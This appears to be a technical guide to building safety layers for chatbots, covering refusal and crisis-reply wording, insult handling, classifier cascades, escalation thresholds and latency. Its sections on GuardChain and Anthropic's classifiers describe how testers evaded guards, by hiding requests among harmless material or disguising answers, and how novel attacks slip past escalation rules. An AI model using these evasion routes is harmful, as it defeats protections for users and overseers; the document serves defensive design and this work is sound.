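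False alarms are a better reason to use evasive replies. A rebuke would insult users who were flagged without having attacked the bot, as many were on Thaurus. Confrontational replies are therefore best kept for flags that are nearly always right, such as matches on a precise pattern for direct insults. If a classifier's flags are mostly wrong, the reply should be one that an innocent person could read without annoyance.

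### Turning down an ordinary request

Most research since 2024 concerns refusals by language models, which often turn down polite requests. According to a later review, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) found that users thought brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the alternatives more closely. They had 480 people in the United States act out harmless or malicious motives, and collected 3,840 ratings of replies written in advance. Flat refusals did worst. Refusals that gave a reason or offered related information did somewhat better. The best alternative to a full answer was partial compliance, their term for a general answer that leaves out the usable details and never mentions a refusal. Compared with a full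 answer, it lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

The participants' assigned motives made hardly any difference. They liked full answers best even when playing someone malicious, so an operator can use their satisfaction to decide how to word a refusal, but not what to refuse.

Partial compliance also hides that the bot has withheld something, which may work once but annoy people later. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who use chatbots for mental health support. One regular user called soft refusals "camouflage" and preferred hard ones, because they let her know that something she had typed had set off the guard. Zheng and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their participants had no time to learn to spot the evasion. A companion bot talks to the same people for months, so it should probably say what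 it is leaving out, even if some users like that less at first.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied nearly 50,000 unscripted comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two models and pick the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time (ties keep this figure below half), refusals on technical grounds 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. A refusal looks especially bad beside another model's answer, so the penalty is probably smaller in an app with a single bot. Longer refusals that dealt with the user's request did better, as did refusals of highly sensitive requests. A team can therefore write a separate reply for each category, with a clause about the subject, instead of one apology for everything.

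Those figures don't justify presenting every refusal as a technical limit. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees liked a line from the companion app Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", because it didn't blame her. But the line is untrue if the operator has decided that the bot will never discuss the topic. "I can get this wrong, and a mistake could hurt you" also avoids blaming the user, and it is true of medical advice.

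Leaving the wording to the model also has drawbacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In 70% of refusals, the model gave an ethical reason, which puts the blame on the user's request. Only 6% cited the model's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots tend to moralize even after apologizing. Someone writing a prepared reply can leave out the moralizing.

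### When the user may be in danger

An evasive reply can amount to abandoning a person in crisis. A mental health professional told Tang and colleagues that someone who already felt hopeless would probably take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me." Chirpy Cardinal's way of changing the subject would make this worse, because someone who has just mentioned suicide should not be asked about their favorite musician.

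A bare hotline number can feel like an evasion too. One interviewee mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and found it infantilizing when the chatbot told him to see a doctor. A disabled woman described suggestions to take a walk outside as ableist. She also avoided 988, the American crisis line, because it had previously checked her location and she feared a police visit. The professionals still generally supported referrals. One user who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to get help later said that it "did the right thing".

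The same study's survey shows a similar split. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), 32 users rated refusals 3.64 on average and 21 professionals rated them 4.07. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term ones. The sample is small, and many of the scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly describe bad experiences.

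Generated replies are kinder about self-harm than about other subjects, but Li, Wang and colleagues found that around 40% of refusals about self-harm still described what the user wanted as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude because many people in this position already feel ashamed. Neither source measured whether particular wordings make people safer, so clinicians should approve the text before anyone uses it.

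California law requires a referral to a crisis service but leaves the wording to the operator. A first draft for adults in the United States might read:

> I'm sorry things are this bad, and I'm glad you told me. If you might act on these thoughts soon, please call 911, or call or text 988 to reach a crisis counselor. Is there someone who could be with you now? I'm an AI and can't send help, but you can keep talking to me here.

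The reply begins with the user's situation because people who see a number first may read no further. Offering texts as well as calls helps someone who can't speak freely, and the question about company gives someone who distrusts hotlines another option. The last sentence states honestly what the bot can do and keeps the conversation open. An operator in another country must replace the numbers, and someone must check regularly that they still work.

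The full crisis message is too strong a response to weak flags, since only 3% of messages scoring between 0.1 and 0.5 in the earlier example were real crises. Several of Tang and colleagues' interviewees wanted the bot to ask what they meant before it refused, and clinicians do much the same when they ask about a patient's plans and access to means. For a weak flag, the bot could ask, "That sounds like a lot. Are you having any thoughts of hurting yourself, or is it more that you're worn out?" If the person says yes, the bot sends the full crisis message. Because an ashamed person may deny such thoughts, the guard should stay on after a "no", and the stack could use a lower threshold for the rest of the conversation.

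After the crisis message, the generative model continues on the same subject, and the answer check runs on every draft. If the user mentions suicide again ten minutes later, a shorter version is better: "You can still call or text 988, and I'm still here. Has anything changed since you first told me?" A user who gets the same paragraph four times may well feel that nobody is listening.

### A set of replies to insults

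The companion bot's policy calls for a persona reply to insults and an end to the conversation after repeated abuse. This set follows that policy:

| Situation | Variants | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of an answer | "Sorry, that missed the point. What were you after?" / "Fair enough. Which part was wrong?" | The model answers |
| Weak flag from the classifier | "Sounds like you've had enough. What happened?" / "That came out strong. Is it me or something else?" | The model answers |
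| First clear insult | "Let's leave out the insults, Sam." / "I'd like to help, Sam, but not with name-calling." / "No need for that, Sam." | A new subject |
| Insult with a request | "I'll help, but please drop the insults." / "Happy to do this without the name-calling." | The model's checked answer |
| Second clear insult | "That's an insult again. If it carries on, I'll end this chat." / "I've asked you to stop. One more and we're done for today." | A new subject |
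| Third clear insult | "I'm ending this chat now. You can start a new one whenever you like." | The software closes the chat |

The replies for weak flags are questions that make sense whether the user is angry with the bot or with a boss. The bot answers the first clear insult by saying briefly that the remark was unwelcome, using the user's name if it knows it, and changing the subject. Using the name and changing the subject did best in the Stanford tests, but nobody has tested the exact combination of all three. The replies contain no jokes, because older raters disliked them, and no claims that the bot feels hurt.

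Repetition makes even a good line sound mechanical. The systems that Cercas Curry and Rieser tested had an average of only 1.3 replies to each abusive message. Writing the objections and the new subjects separately is an easy way to get variety, since four objections and ten subjects make 40 different replies. The software should choose at random among the lines it hasn't yet used in the conversation, and remember between visits which ones it has used. Choosing the subject at random, as Xu and colleagues did in 2020, is simpler than finding one the user likes, but a subject the user raised earlier is usually better.

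Someone still has to read the combined replies aloud. "No need for that, Sam. So, what's your favorite animal?" is a little abrupt but acceptable, while the same question sounds absurd after a warning that the chat may end. Variants of a reply also have to mean the same thing, or users will get different treatment by chance. In prepared answers about rival political candidates, even a small difference can look like bias.

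The reply in the last row also needs code that closes the conversation. Guey and colleagues note that a model's statement that it is leaving the conversation is not evidence that the application has closed anything. If the bot announces the end and then answers the next insult, users will learn that it doesn't act on its warnings.

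## Ordering the layers and deciding when to escalate

A message can call for two prepared replies at once. For example, a user of the companion bot might write, "You're useless, and I don't want to be alive." The first half matches a pattern for insults, and the second half calls for the crisis message. The household assistant in the first example sends its persona reply as soon as an insult pattern matches, before any classifier runs. A companion bot built the same way would send this user a request to leave out the insults instead of the crisis message.

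The companion bot therefore has to run its crisis check on every message, including those that match a milder rule, and the most serious flag has to determine the reply. A layer can safely skip the later layers only if they couldn't find anything more serious in the message. An expression that has to match the whole message, such as "please stop talking", meets this condition, but a pattern that matches three words in the middle of a message doesn't, because the rest of the message is still unchecked.

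For everything else, the best order depends on how the layers' errors combine and on what each layer costs.

### Blocking on one flag or on two

Khatri and colleagues tested a word list and a classifier on socialbot conversations. The word list had a recall of 0.246 and a false positive rate of 0.001, while the final classifier had a recall of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 0.03. If a team blocks any message that either layer flags, and the two layers' errors are independent, both miss 0.754 × 0.08, or 6%, of unwanted messages, so joint recall is 0.94. Both pass 0.999 × 0.97, or 96.9%, of acceptable messages, so the joint false positive rate is 0.031. Adding a layer under this rule can never lower recall or the false positive rate, because a new layer can add flags but can't remove any.

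If the team blocks only messages that both layers flag, adding a layer can only reduce the number of blocked messages. Recall falls to 0.246 × 0.92, or 0.23, and the false positive rate falls to 0.001 × 0.03, or three in 100,000.

The independence assumption matters most for the 8% of unwanted messages that the classifier misses. Joint recall under the first rule is 0.92 + 0.08 × q, where q is the share of those misses that the list catches. If the two layers are independent, q equals the list's overall recall, 0.246. If the classifier already catches everything the list catches, q is zero, recall stays at 0.92, and the list adds only speed. q is probably close to zero, because the classifier's training data included three million sentences chosen because they contained a listed word. A team can measure q by running the list on unwanted messages that its classifier missed.

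Now add a third layer, a larger classifier that reads only what the first classifier flags and must confirm each flag before the stack blocks anything. Assume that it confirms 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false alarms. These are the results for 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are unwanted. "Full overlap" means that the classifier catches everything the list catches, and the false alarms assume independence:

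| Rule | Unwanted messages flagged, independent errors | Unwanted messages flagged, full overlap | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 246 | 246 | 99 |
| Classifier only | 920 | 920 | 2,970 |
| Either may block | 940 | 920 | 3,066 |
| Both must flag | 226 | 246 | 3 |
| Third layer confirms the classifier's flags | 874 | 874 | 297 |
| List may block; third layer confirms the classifier's other flags | 905 | 886 | 396 |

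The third layer removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but also 46 correct flags, raising the classifier's precision from 24% to 75%. With this layer in place, the list adds 12 correct flags even with full overlap, because it blocks some plain cases that the third layer would have wrongly released. The list also adds 99 false alarms, so on these figures it is worth keeping only if a miss is at least eight times as bad as a false alarm.

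The third layer's error rates must come from messages that the classifier flagged, since those are harder than ordinary ones. If the third layer wrongly confirmed 40% of the false alarms instead of 10%, precision would be 42%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) shows the same mistake when a cheap generative model passes questions to an expensive one. In its example, half the questions are easy, and the cheap model answers all of those correctly. The expensive model gets 60% of all questions right but only 20% of the hard ones. Someone who used the 60% figure would expect the pair to answer 80% of questions correctly, but it answers 60% correctly because the expensive model receives only hard questions.

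If the stack blocks a message when any layer flags it, or only when every layer does, the order of the layers affects how often a layer can be skipped, but not the verdict. If the list runs first and blocks whatever it matches, the classifier can skip only 345 of the 100,000 messages. Because nearly all messages are acceptable, a first layer can save much work only if it can approve messages without further checks as well as block them.

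### When a cheap first stage pays

In a cascade, every message goes through the first stage, which takes computing time c1, and a share e of messages also goes through the second, which takes c2. The expected time per message is c1 + e·c2. Running the second stage on every message takes c2 per message, so the cascade saves time if c1 + e·c2 < c2, or equivalently if e < 1 − c1/c2. The household assistant's classifiers took 15 and 400 milliseconds, so a cascade saves time as long as the small one escalates fewer than 96% of messages. If the first stage takes a third as long as the second, it has to escalate fewer than two-thirds.

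Most cascades easily pass this test, but their cost can't fall below c1. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of its inputs, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as the second stage alone. Halving the escalated share would reduce this to 0.38, while halving the cost of the first stage would reduce it to 0.27, so the team should look for a cheaper first stage before trying to escalate less.

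A cascade that blocks only when the second stage agrees follows the both-must-flag rule, so its recall can't exceed that of the first stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms, though, because the second stage can clear them. Suppose 1% of a service's messages are unwanted, and the first stage has a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.10. It would escalate about 11% of traffic and miss 1% of the unwanted messages. If it were the only guard, about ten of every eleven messages it flagged would be false alarms.

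The formula also assumes that escalated messages cost as much to check as any others. In Elbakoury and colleagues' example, the expensive model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one and gets 2% of requests. Routing then cuts the bill by a factor of almost 17 if all requests are the same length, but by less than 1.5 if the escalated ones are 100 times as long. The effect is milder for guards, but a doubtful message often comes late in a long conversation, and the second stage may have to read all of it. So the team should measure c2 on escalated messages.

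In a chain of three or more stages, comparing each stage only with the next can lead a team to remove a useful one. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which the stages cost 1, 2 and 100. The first settles only 10% of messages. Since it costs half as much as the second, by the test above it would be worth keeping only if it settled more than half of them. But the second stage can't settle those 10% either, so without the first stage they would all go on to the third. The full chain costs 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.8 per message, compared with 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22 without the first stage. In a guard, a pattern rule could be useful in the same way if it recognizes a few odd formats that a middle-sized classifier would be unsure about. The reliable test is to compare the cost of the whole chain with and without the stage.

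### A word list as the tiebreaker

Alquist, the Czech Technical University's socialbot in the fifth Alexa Prize, applies its word list after the classifiers. *Alquist 5.0* (2024) first tests the classifiers alone. The team had ChatGPT play a badly behaved user and write 1,000 unsafe messages, collected answers from several chatbots, and ran classifiers for hateful, offensive and biased language on the answers. Four students judged every flagged answer. On average, 32% of the flags were false alarms, meaning that at least three of the students called the answer safe.

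Precision was therefore 68% on conversations designed to go wrong. It would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, which has fewer unsafe answers. The students judged only flagged answers, so the experiment didn't measure how many unsafe ones the classifiers missed.

The team concluded that its training data didn't capture the nuances of harmful language and added a list of unsafe words and phrases. In the combined filter, an answer passes if all the classifiers label it safe with an average score over 80% (the score is called "accuracy" in the paper but is apparently confidence). If the average is below 80%, the list determines whether the answer passes. This filter's F1 was 6.5% higher than that of the classifiers alone.

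The design probably helps because it no longer blocks weakly flagged answers that contain no listed word, but it also releases the unsafe ones among them. Khatri and colleagues' list caught only a quarter of unwanted utterances, and a list would presumably do even worse on those that classifiers are unsure about. Checking a list takes little compute, but it is a poor way to settle uncertain cases.

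False alarms also remained. The combined filter flagged a dictionary-style definition of homosexuality and the reply "Me too, I do not like cats that much", said to a user who preferred dogs. The team accepted that its list might keep Alquist away from some subjects, because the competition's safety rules left little room for compromise.

### GuardChain

A larger classifier should be a better tiebreaker than a word list. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of this kind called GuardChain, which detects jailbreaks, or messages written to get a model past its safety rules. GuardChain first applies regular expressions. It then uses LightGBM, a set of decision trees that scores counts of words and letter sequences and runs on an ordinary processor (a CPU). The last stage uses Mamba, a neural network with 130 million parameters that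 needs a graphics processor (a GPU), which costs more to rent than a CPU.

The team gathered 43,523 messages from nine public collections and tested its classifiers in three ways:

- **Familiar:** training and test messages came from all nine collections.
- **Unfamiliar:** the test messages came from five collections and the training messages from the other four.
- **Disguised:** the familiar messages, with altered spelling and invisible characters.

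The table gives F1 scores. The team estimated the cost per million messages from response times on its own machines and Amazon's rental prices.

| Variant | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Disguised | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a simpler CPU classifier) | 96.4 | 42.4 | 91.0 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM alone | 96.8 | 41.2 | 94.8 | $2.77 |
| Mamba alone | 96.0 | 98.1 | 92.7 | $6.80 |
| Gemma-2B (a larger GPU model) alone | 97.4 | 79.5 | 68.7 | $13.54 |
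| Regular expressions + LightGBM | 90.9 | 43.5 | 94.2 | – |
| Regular expressions + LightGBM + Mamba | 91.1 | 57.3 | 94.2 | – |

On familiar messages, the chain did worse than LightGBM alone. LightGBM made 199 errors on 5,924 messages, while the chain's F1 of 90.9 implies roughly 600. The regular expressions decided 1,051 of these messages before LightGBM saw them. If a match always means a block, as seems likely, about 400 of those matches were false alarms. Mamba couldn't correct them because only 1.9% of messages reached it. Letting an early layer block on its own is risky when its patterns are loose. The regular expressions made the CPU-only chain about a third faster than LightGBM, but they also added many errors.

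Mamba scored 98.1 on unfamiliar messages, but 97% of those messages were attacks, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 98.5. Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless messages. All three of Mamba's scores also came from the same trained version, so it may have seen messages from the "unfamiliar" collections during training. Training on all nine collections raised Gemma-2B's score on the same test from 79.5 to 99.7.

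#### Attacks that never escalate

LightGBM blocks a message that scores above 0.65, passes one that scores below 0.35, and escalates anything in between. These thresholds set a margin of 0.15 on either side of 0.5. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 changed F1 by no more than 0.2 points on familiar and disguised messages, but lowered it from 57.3 to 47.8 on unfamiliar ones.

Without Mamba, the chain missed 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks, or 72%. At least 397 of these misses must have fallen within the margin, because adding Mamba, which reads only escalated messages, reduced the total to 1,910. Majhi and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe all 2,307 as confident mistakes outside the margin. LightGBM confidently passed at most 60% of the attacks.

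New kinds of attack are still a serious weakness. LightGBM gives almost no weight to words that were absent from its training data, so a new kind of attack can get a low score instead of a borderline one. An escalation rule based only on the score then misses the attack. A wider escalation margin catches some of these attacks, but not those that score near zero. The team suggests widening the margin when a second signal, such as a high share of unknown letter sequences, shows that a message is unusual.

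On unfamiliar messages, the full chain sent 20.3% of traffic to Mamba. Majhi and colleagues put the chain's cost at $3.58 per million messages, but they count the cost of only one classifier for each message. Escalated messages go through both LightGBM and Mamba, so the cost is $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15, which is 39% less than running Mamba on everything. The chain also missed 1,910 attacks, while Mamba alone missed about 80, so most of the saving came from not checking messages that needed it.

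The formula suggests that it would be better to run the support vector machine first. It scored almost as well as LightGBM on familiar messages and slightly better on unfamiliar ones, at a sixteenth of the cost. A team could run it on every message and send 38% of them to Mamba for $2.77, the same amount that LightGBM costs by itself.

Majhi and colleagues also compared the errors of the two kinds of classifier on familiar messages. Only 23% of the errors of a support vector machine and Mamba overlapped, and they concluded that the two fail on different inputs. The two do complement each other, but their errors are not independent. Each misclassified only 4% of messages, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on fewer than two messages in a thousand. The actual number was at least five times that, so a team that multiplied the two error rates would badly underestimate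 how often both are wrong.

### Anthropic's exchange classifier and cascade

GuardChain checks only the user's message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four guards at Anthropic that check both the user's messages and the model's replies. These guards are meant to stop jailbreaks that draw out detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions of this kind.

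In the older design, one classifier reads the user's message and another reads the answer without seeing the message. Testers got past it by hiding the request among harmless material or by having the model disguise its answer so that it seemed innocent to anyone who hadn't read the request. An exchange classifier replaced both classifiers. It reads the message and then the answer as the model writes it, with the whole conversation as context. It used 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read the answers.

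To reduce compute, the team built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first runs on all traffic, is about a third of the size of the second, and uses about a third of the compute. It can't refuse a request by itself, so the team could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It sends about 10% of traffic to the second.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's total compute. If running the second stage on all traffic would take 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes 0.333 units and running the second stage on the escalated tenth takes 0.1. The first stage's share is therefore 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, which matches the reported figure.

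The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, which had already cut the second-stage classifier's compute by a factor of three. The two-stage arrangement contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

#### Filtering by topic first

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (August 2025), quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a first stage in which a fast classifier decides only whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a second check that uses more compute runs on it. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks instead.

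A topic is usually easier to recognize than an intention, so a topic filter like OpenAI's can probably be small and still miss little. But it also sends biology students' homework to the second stage, which makes it expensive to run on a service with many such users, and an attack that hides the subject could get past it. For the companion bot, a topic filter would suit a rare but serious subject like suicide. The filter couldn't distinguish a person in danger from someone writing an essay, so the next layer would do that.

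#### A first stage that costs almost nothing

Since the first stage accounted for most of the cascade's computation, Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe. As a generative model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe reuses these activations, multiplying them by learned weights and adding the results to get a score. In Anthropic's example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

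Training the probe was less simple, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. An answer may begin harmlessly and turn harmful halfway through, and ordinary training would then penalize the probe for giving the harmless half a low score. The team made two changes:

- It averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag.
- It gave each position a weight that grows exponentially with its score. A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3.

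Training therefore barely penalizes the guard for giving the beginning of a harmful answer a low score, but it heavily penalizes a confident flag anywhere in a harmless answer. This suits a guard that checks the answer as the model generates it, because a single flag stops the answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as the larger of the cascade's two text classifiers, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. To reduce shared errors, it can therefore be better to add a layer that works from different evidence, even if it is no more accurate.

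The final system runs the probe on all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a text classifier. For escalated exchanges, the combined score is 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. Each score is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so zero means even odds. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, or a 31% probability of harm. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the combined score is 0.1, or just over 50%. A strongly negative classifier score will therefore cancel the probe's flag, but a slightly negative one may not.

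Only a team that runs its own generative model can use a probe, since the probe needs the model's activations. The team also has to train a new probe whenever it changes the model.

#### The four systems compared

Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 for breaking the guards. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Compute is reported relative to the older design, and refusals are reported as a share of real traffic.

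| System | Relative cost | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result, and the cascade formula roughly predicts it. The first stage uses almost no compute, so nearly all of the total comes from the 5.5% of traffic that escalates. If the second stage uses about 50 on this scale, a third of the exchange classifier's 150, the formula predicts 2.75, not far from the reported 3.5.

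The figures for attacks are much less certain because they depend on a handful of successes. At the older design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This test therefore can't show that the final system is stronger than the cascade, though it may well be the strongest of the four. Anthropic also changed the bounties and replaced half of the questions before testing the last two systems.

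The final system refuses about 500 requests in a million (0.05%), more than the exchange classifier (380) or the cascade (360). Cunningham and colleagues compare its rate with the 0.38% in Anthropic's 2025 paper on the first version of these classifiers, but the older design in their own table has a rate of 0.073%. The rates come from different periods, and the final system's comes from a month in which it scored real traffic without acting on it.

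Nobody in the bounty program found a way to get all eight answers from the cascade in the required detail, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper mentions this only in a footnote and gives no matching result for the final system. A low success rate among bounty hunters therefore shows that an attack is hard to find, but not that a determined expert would fail.

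### Where to put the escalation band

In the invented figures for the crisis classifier, most of the false alarms came from 6,000 messages that scored between 0.1 and 0.5, of which only 180 were real crises. Suppose the team sends these messages to a more careful check that confirms 90% of the real crises and 20% of the false alarms. The check misses 18 crises and prevents 4,656 needless messages. Under the companion bot's policy, one missed crisis is as bad as 50 needless messages, so the check is well worth having because the 18 missed crises count as only 900 needless messages.

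The next group up has 1,100 messages that scored between 0.5 and 0.9, of which 165 were real crises. The same check would miss 16 or 17 of those crises, which counts as much as sending 825 needless crisis messages, and would prevent only 748 needless ones. The bot should therefore send the crisis message at once for this group.

The same comparison gives the edges of the band. Let p be the share of real crises among messages with a given score. The expected loss per message is 50p for passing it, 1 − p for sending the crisis message at once, and 5p + 0.2(1 − p) for using the careful check. Ignoring the computing required, the check is the best choice when p is between about 0.4% and 14%. The bot should pass messages below that range and send the crisis message immediately for those above it.

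With the careful check, a message is worth acting on if it has at least a 0.4% chance of being a real crisis, down from 2%. The team can therefore lower the first threshold below 0.1 and catch some of the 93 crises that the classifier used to miss.

A fixed margin like GuardChain's would put the band in the wrong place. With a margin of 0.15 around a threshold of 0.1, the band runs from 0 to 0.25. It would escalate nearly all of the 92,500 messages that score below 0.1 and miss every doubtful one between 0.25 and 0.5. Majhi and colleagues had this problem when they tried GuardChain on toxic comments, for which LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15. The chain escalated 99.5% of the messages. At that rate, a first stage saves money only if it costs less than 0.5% as much as the second.

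## Meeting the time limit and checking answers while they are written

A careful second check catches most of the doubtful crises, but the user has to wait for it. The length of the wait depends on how fast the check is, where it runs, and whether it must finish before the user sees anything.

### Where the delay comes from

Part of the delay comes from passing messages between systems. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) puts the network delay of cloud moderation services at 100 to 300 milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at the ride-booking company Uber. The team first tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving time kept these from reliably answering within 100 milliseconds, so it runs an open model on its own machines. Local communication can also add significant delay. In the two-stage cascade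 timed in *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026), handing a message locally to the second stage took 28.8 milliseconds, longer than the 21.8 milliseconds that stage needed to judge it.

A message may also have to wait in a queue. In the simplest model of a queue, if a machine is busy half the time, a request waits on average as long as it takes to process one request. If the machine is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is nine times as long.

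The longest wait is usually for the generative model, because a guard that judges complete answers can't start until the model has finished writing.

Half of all requests finish within the median delay, which describes a typical turn but is a poor guide to the slowest ones. Engineers usually describe those by the 99th percentile, the delay that 99% of requests stay within. One version of Reflex-Guard has a median of 42 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 285 milliseconds.

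A turn that depends on several calls is slow more often than any one of them. Suppose a turn needs five calls in series, such as speech recognition, a check of the message, the generative model, a check of the answer and speech synthesis, and each is slow 1% of the time. If the calls are independent, 4.9% of turns (1 − 0.99⁵) include a slow call, and a conversation of 20 turns has a 63% chance of at least one slow turn. Running calls in parallel shortens the typical turn, but a turn that needs every result is still slow whenever one call is. Calls that share a busy processor tend to be slow together, so fewer turns are slow, but often with several delays in the same turn.

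### Three guards and their measured delays

Persona Guardrail checks whether each message and each answer fits the job of the assistant it protects. Uber's target is for 90% of calls to the guard model to take under 100 milliseconds. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Three other choices keep it fast:

- It replies with a single token, "allow" or "block", so nearly all of its time goes into reading.
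- About 93% of what it reads is the same set of instructions every time. The server stores the result of reading them, which leaves about a fourteenth of the text to process.
- It rejects any input longer than 4,096 tokens before a graphics processor starts work on it.

The length limit affected 2.1% of production traffic. Pal and colleagues report that the guard wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate traffic, so the limit may turn away more people than the guard does by mistake. An operator with such a limit needs a prepared reply that asks for a shorter message.

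A smaller model would not have helped. One with 3 billion parameters had a median response time of 81 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the chosen model in the same test. However, it approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests, while the chosen model approved at least 99%.

Reflex-Guard converts a message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and passes them to a simple classifier. COGNIT-Guard runs a fast classifier on an ordinary processor and sends doubtful messages to a 322-million-parameter model on a specialized chip. Both check only the user's message.

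| Guard | Hardware | Load | Median | Slow requests | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Guardrail | One accelerator, type not named | 5 to 50 requests a second | 19–25 ms | 57–61 ms (90th percentile), 77–104 ms (99th) | Model call only |
| Reflex-Guard with LightGBM | Tesla T4 graphics processor | One at a time, 100 messages | 42 ms | 285 ms (99th) | Whole local check |
| COGNIT-Guard | Xeon processor and Ascend 910C chip | One at a time, 130 messages | 39 ms | 76 ms (95th) | Whole local check |

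The three guards can't be ranked on these figures because the hardware, the load and the parts timed all differ. Even the same model's times can vary widely. Persona Guardrail's model took a median of 95 milliseconds in the comparison of models and about 25 or less in the later load test. Pal and colleagues attribute a reduction of only about 30% to their new serving system, so other differences in the test conditions must account for much of the gap.

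Heavier load mainly affected the slowest requests. As traffic on Persona Guardrail rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, median latency stayed within six milliseconds, but the 99th percentile rose by more than a third and passed 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second. The accelerator was never more than 65% busy. Reflex-Guard and COGNIT-Guard have not been tested this way, because each handled one message at a time. Reflex-Guard's test also used only 100 messages, so its 99th percentile depends on the one or two slowest.

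Headline times often leave out some of the processing. The headline result from Ahmed and colleagues combines one classifier's 95.9% recall with another's time of 37.6 milliseconds, which excludes overheads such as data conversion. The classifier with 95.9% recall had a median time of 53 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 464. COGNIT-Guard's fast classifier takes 10.5 milliseconds if the software has already prepared its input, but 38.9 if it hasn't.

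That makes COGNIT-Guard's "fast" stage slower than the larger model, which takes 21.8 milliseconds. The cascade saves time only because handing a message over is so slow. By Chen's figures, if the handover took less than about 19 milliseconds, sending every message straight to the larger model would be quicker.

### Ways to arrange the checks

Suppose a text chat uses a model that produces its first token after 0.4 seconds and then writes 50 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer takes 6.4 seconds. Assume also that checking a message, sentence or answer takes 25 milliseconds, the highest of Persona Guardrail's median times, and that checking a single token takes 24 milliseconds, which Lenin and colleagues measured for HaloGuard 2.0 when it monitored 64 answers at once on one H100 graphics processor.

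| Arrangement | First words appear after | What the user may see before a block |
|---|---|---|
| Check the message, then generate | 0.43 s | Nothing if the message is flagged; otherwise a harmful answer in full |
| Check the message during generation, holding the answer until the verdict | 0.40 s | The same |
| Check the finished answer, then show it | 6.4 s | Nothing |
| Show the answer at once and check it when finished | 0.40 s | The whole answer |
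| Check and release one sentence at a time | 0.8 s | Earlier sentences that passed |
| Check each token and hold back the latest 40 | 1.2 s | Anything harmful written more than 40 tokens before the flag |
| Check each token while showing it at once | 0.40 s | Everything up to the flag |

Checking the message before generation adds the full time of the check to every turn, which is 25 milliseconds on a typical turn and 104 on a slow one. If the message is blocked, the generative model does not run.

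Running the check alongside generation hides the delay even in the slow case, because the result arrives well before the model's first token. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard receives the user's message at the same time as the generative model, and the application can stop the conversation if the guard flags the message. The operator pays for a little unused generation but can cancel it as soon as the result arrives. This doesn't suit an agent that can also take actions. Canceling a reply won't reverse a payment the model has already made, which is a good reason to make the model wait for the guard, as Uber does.

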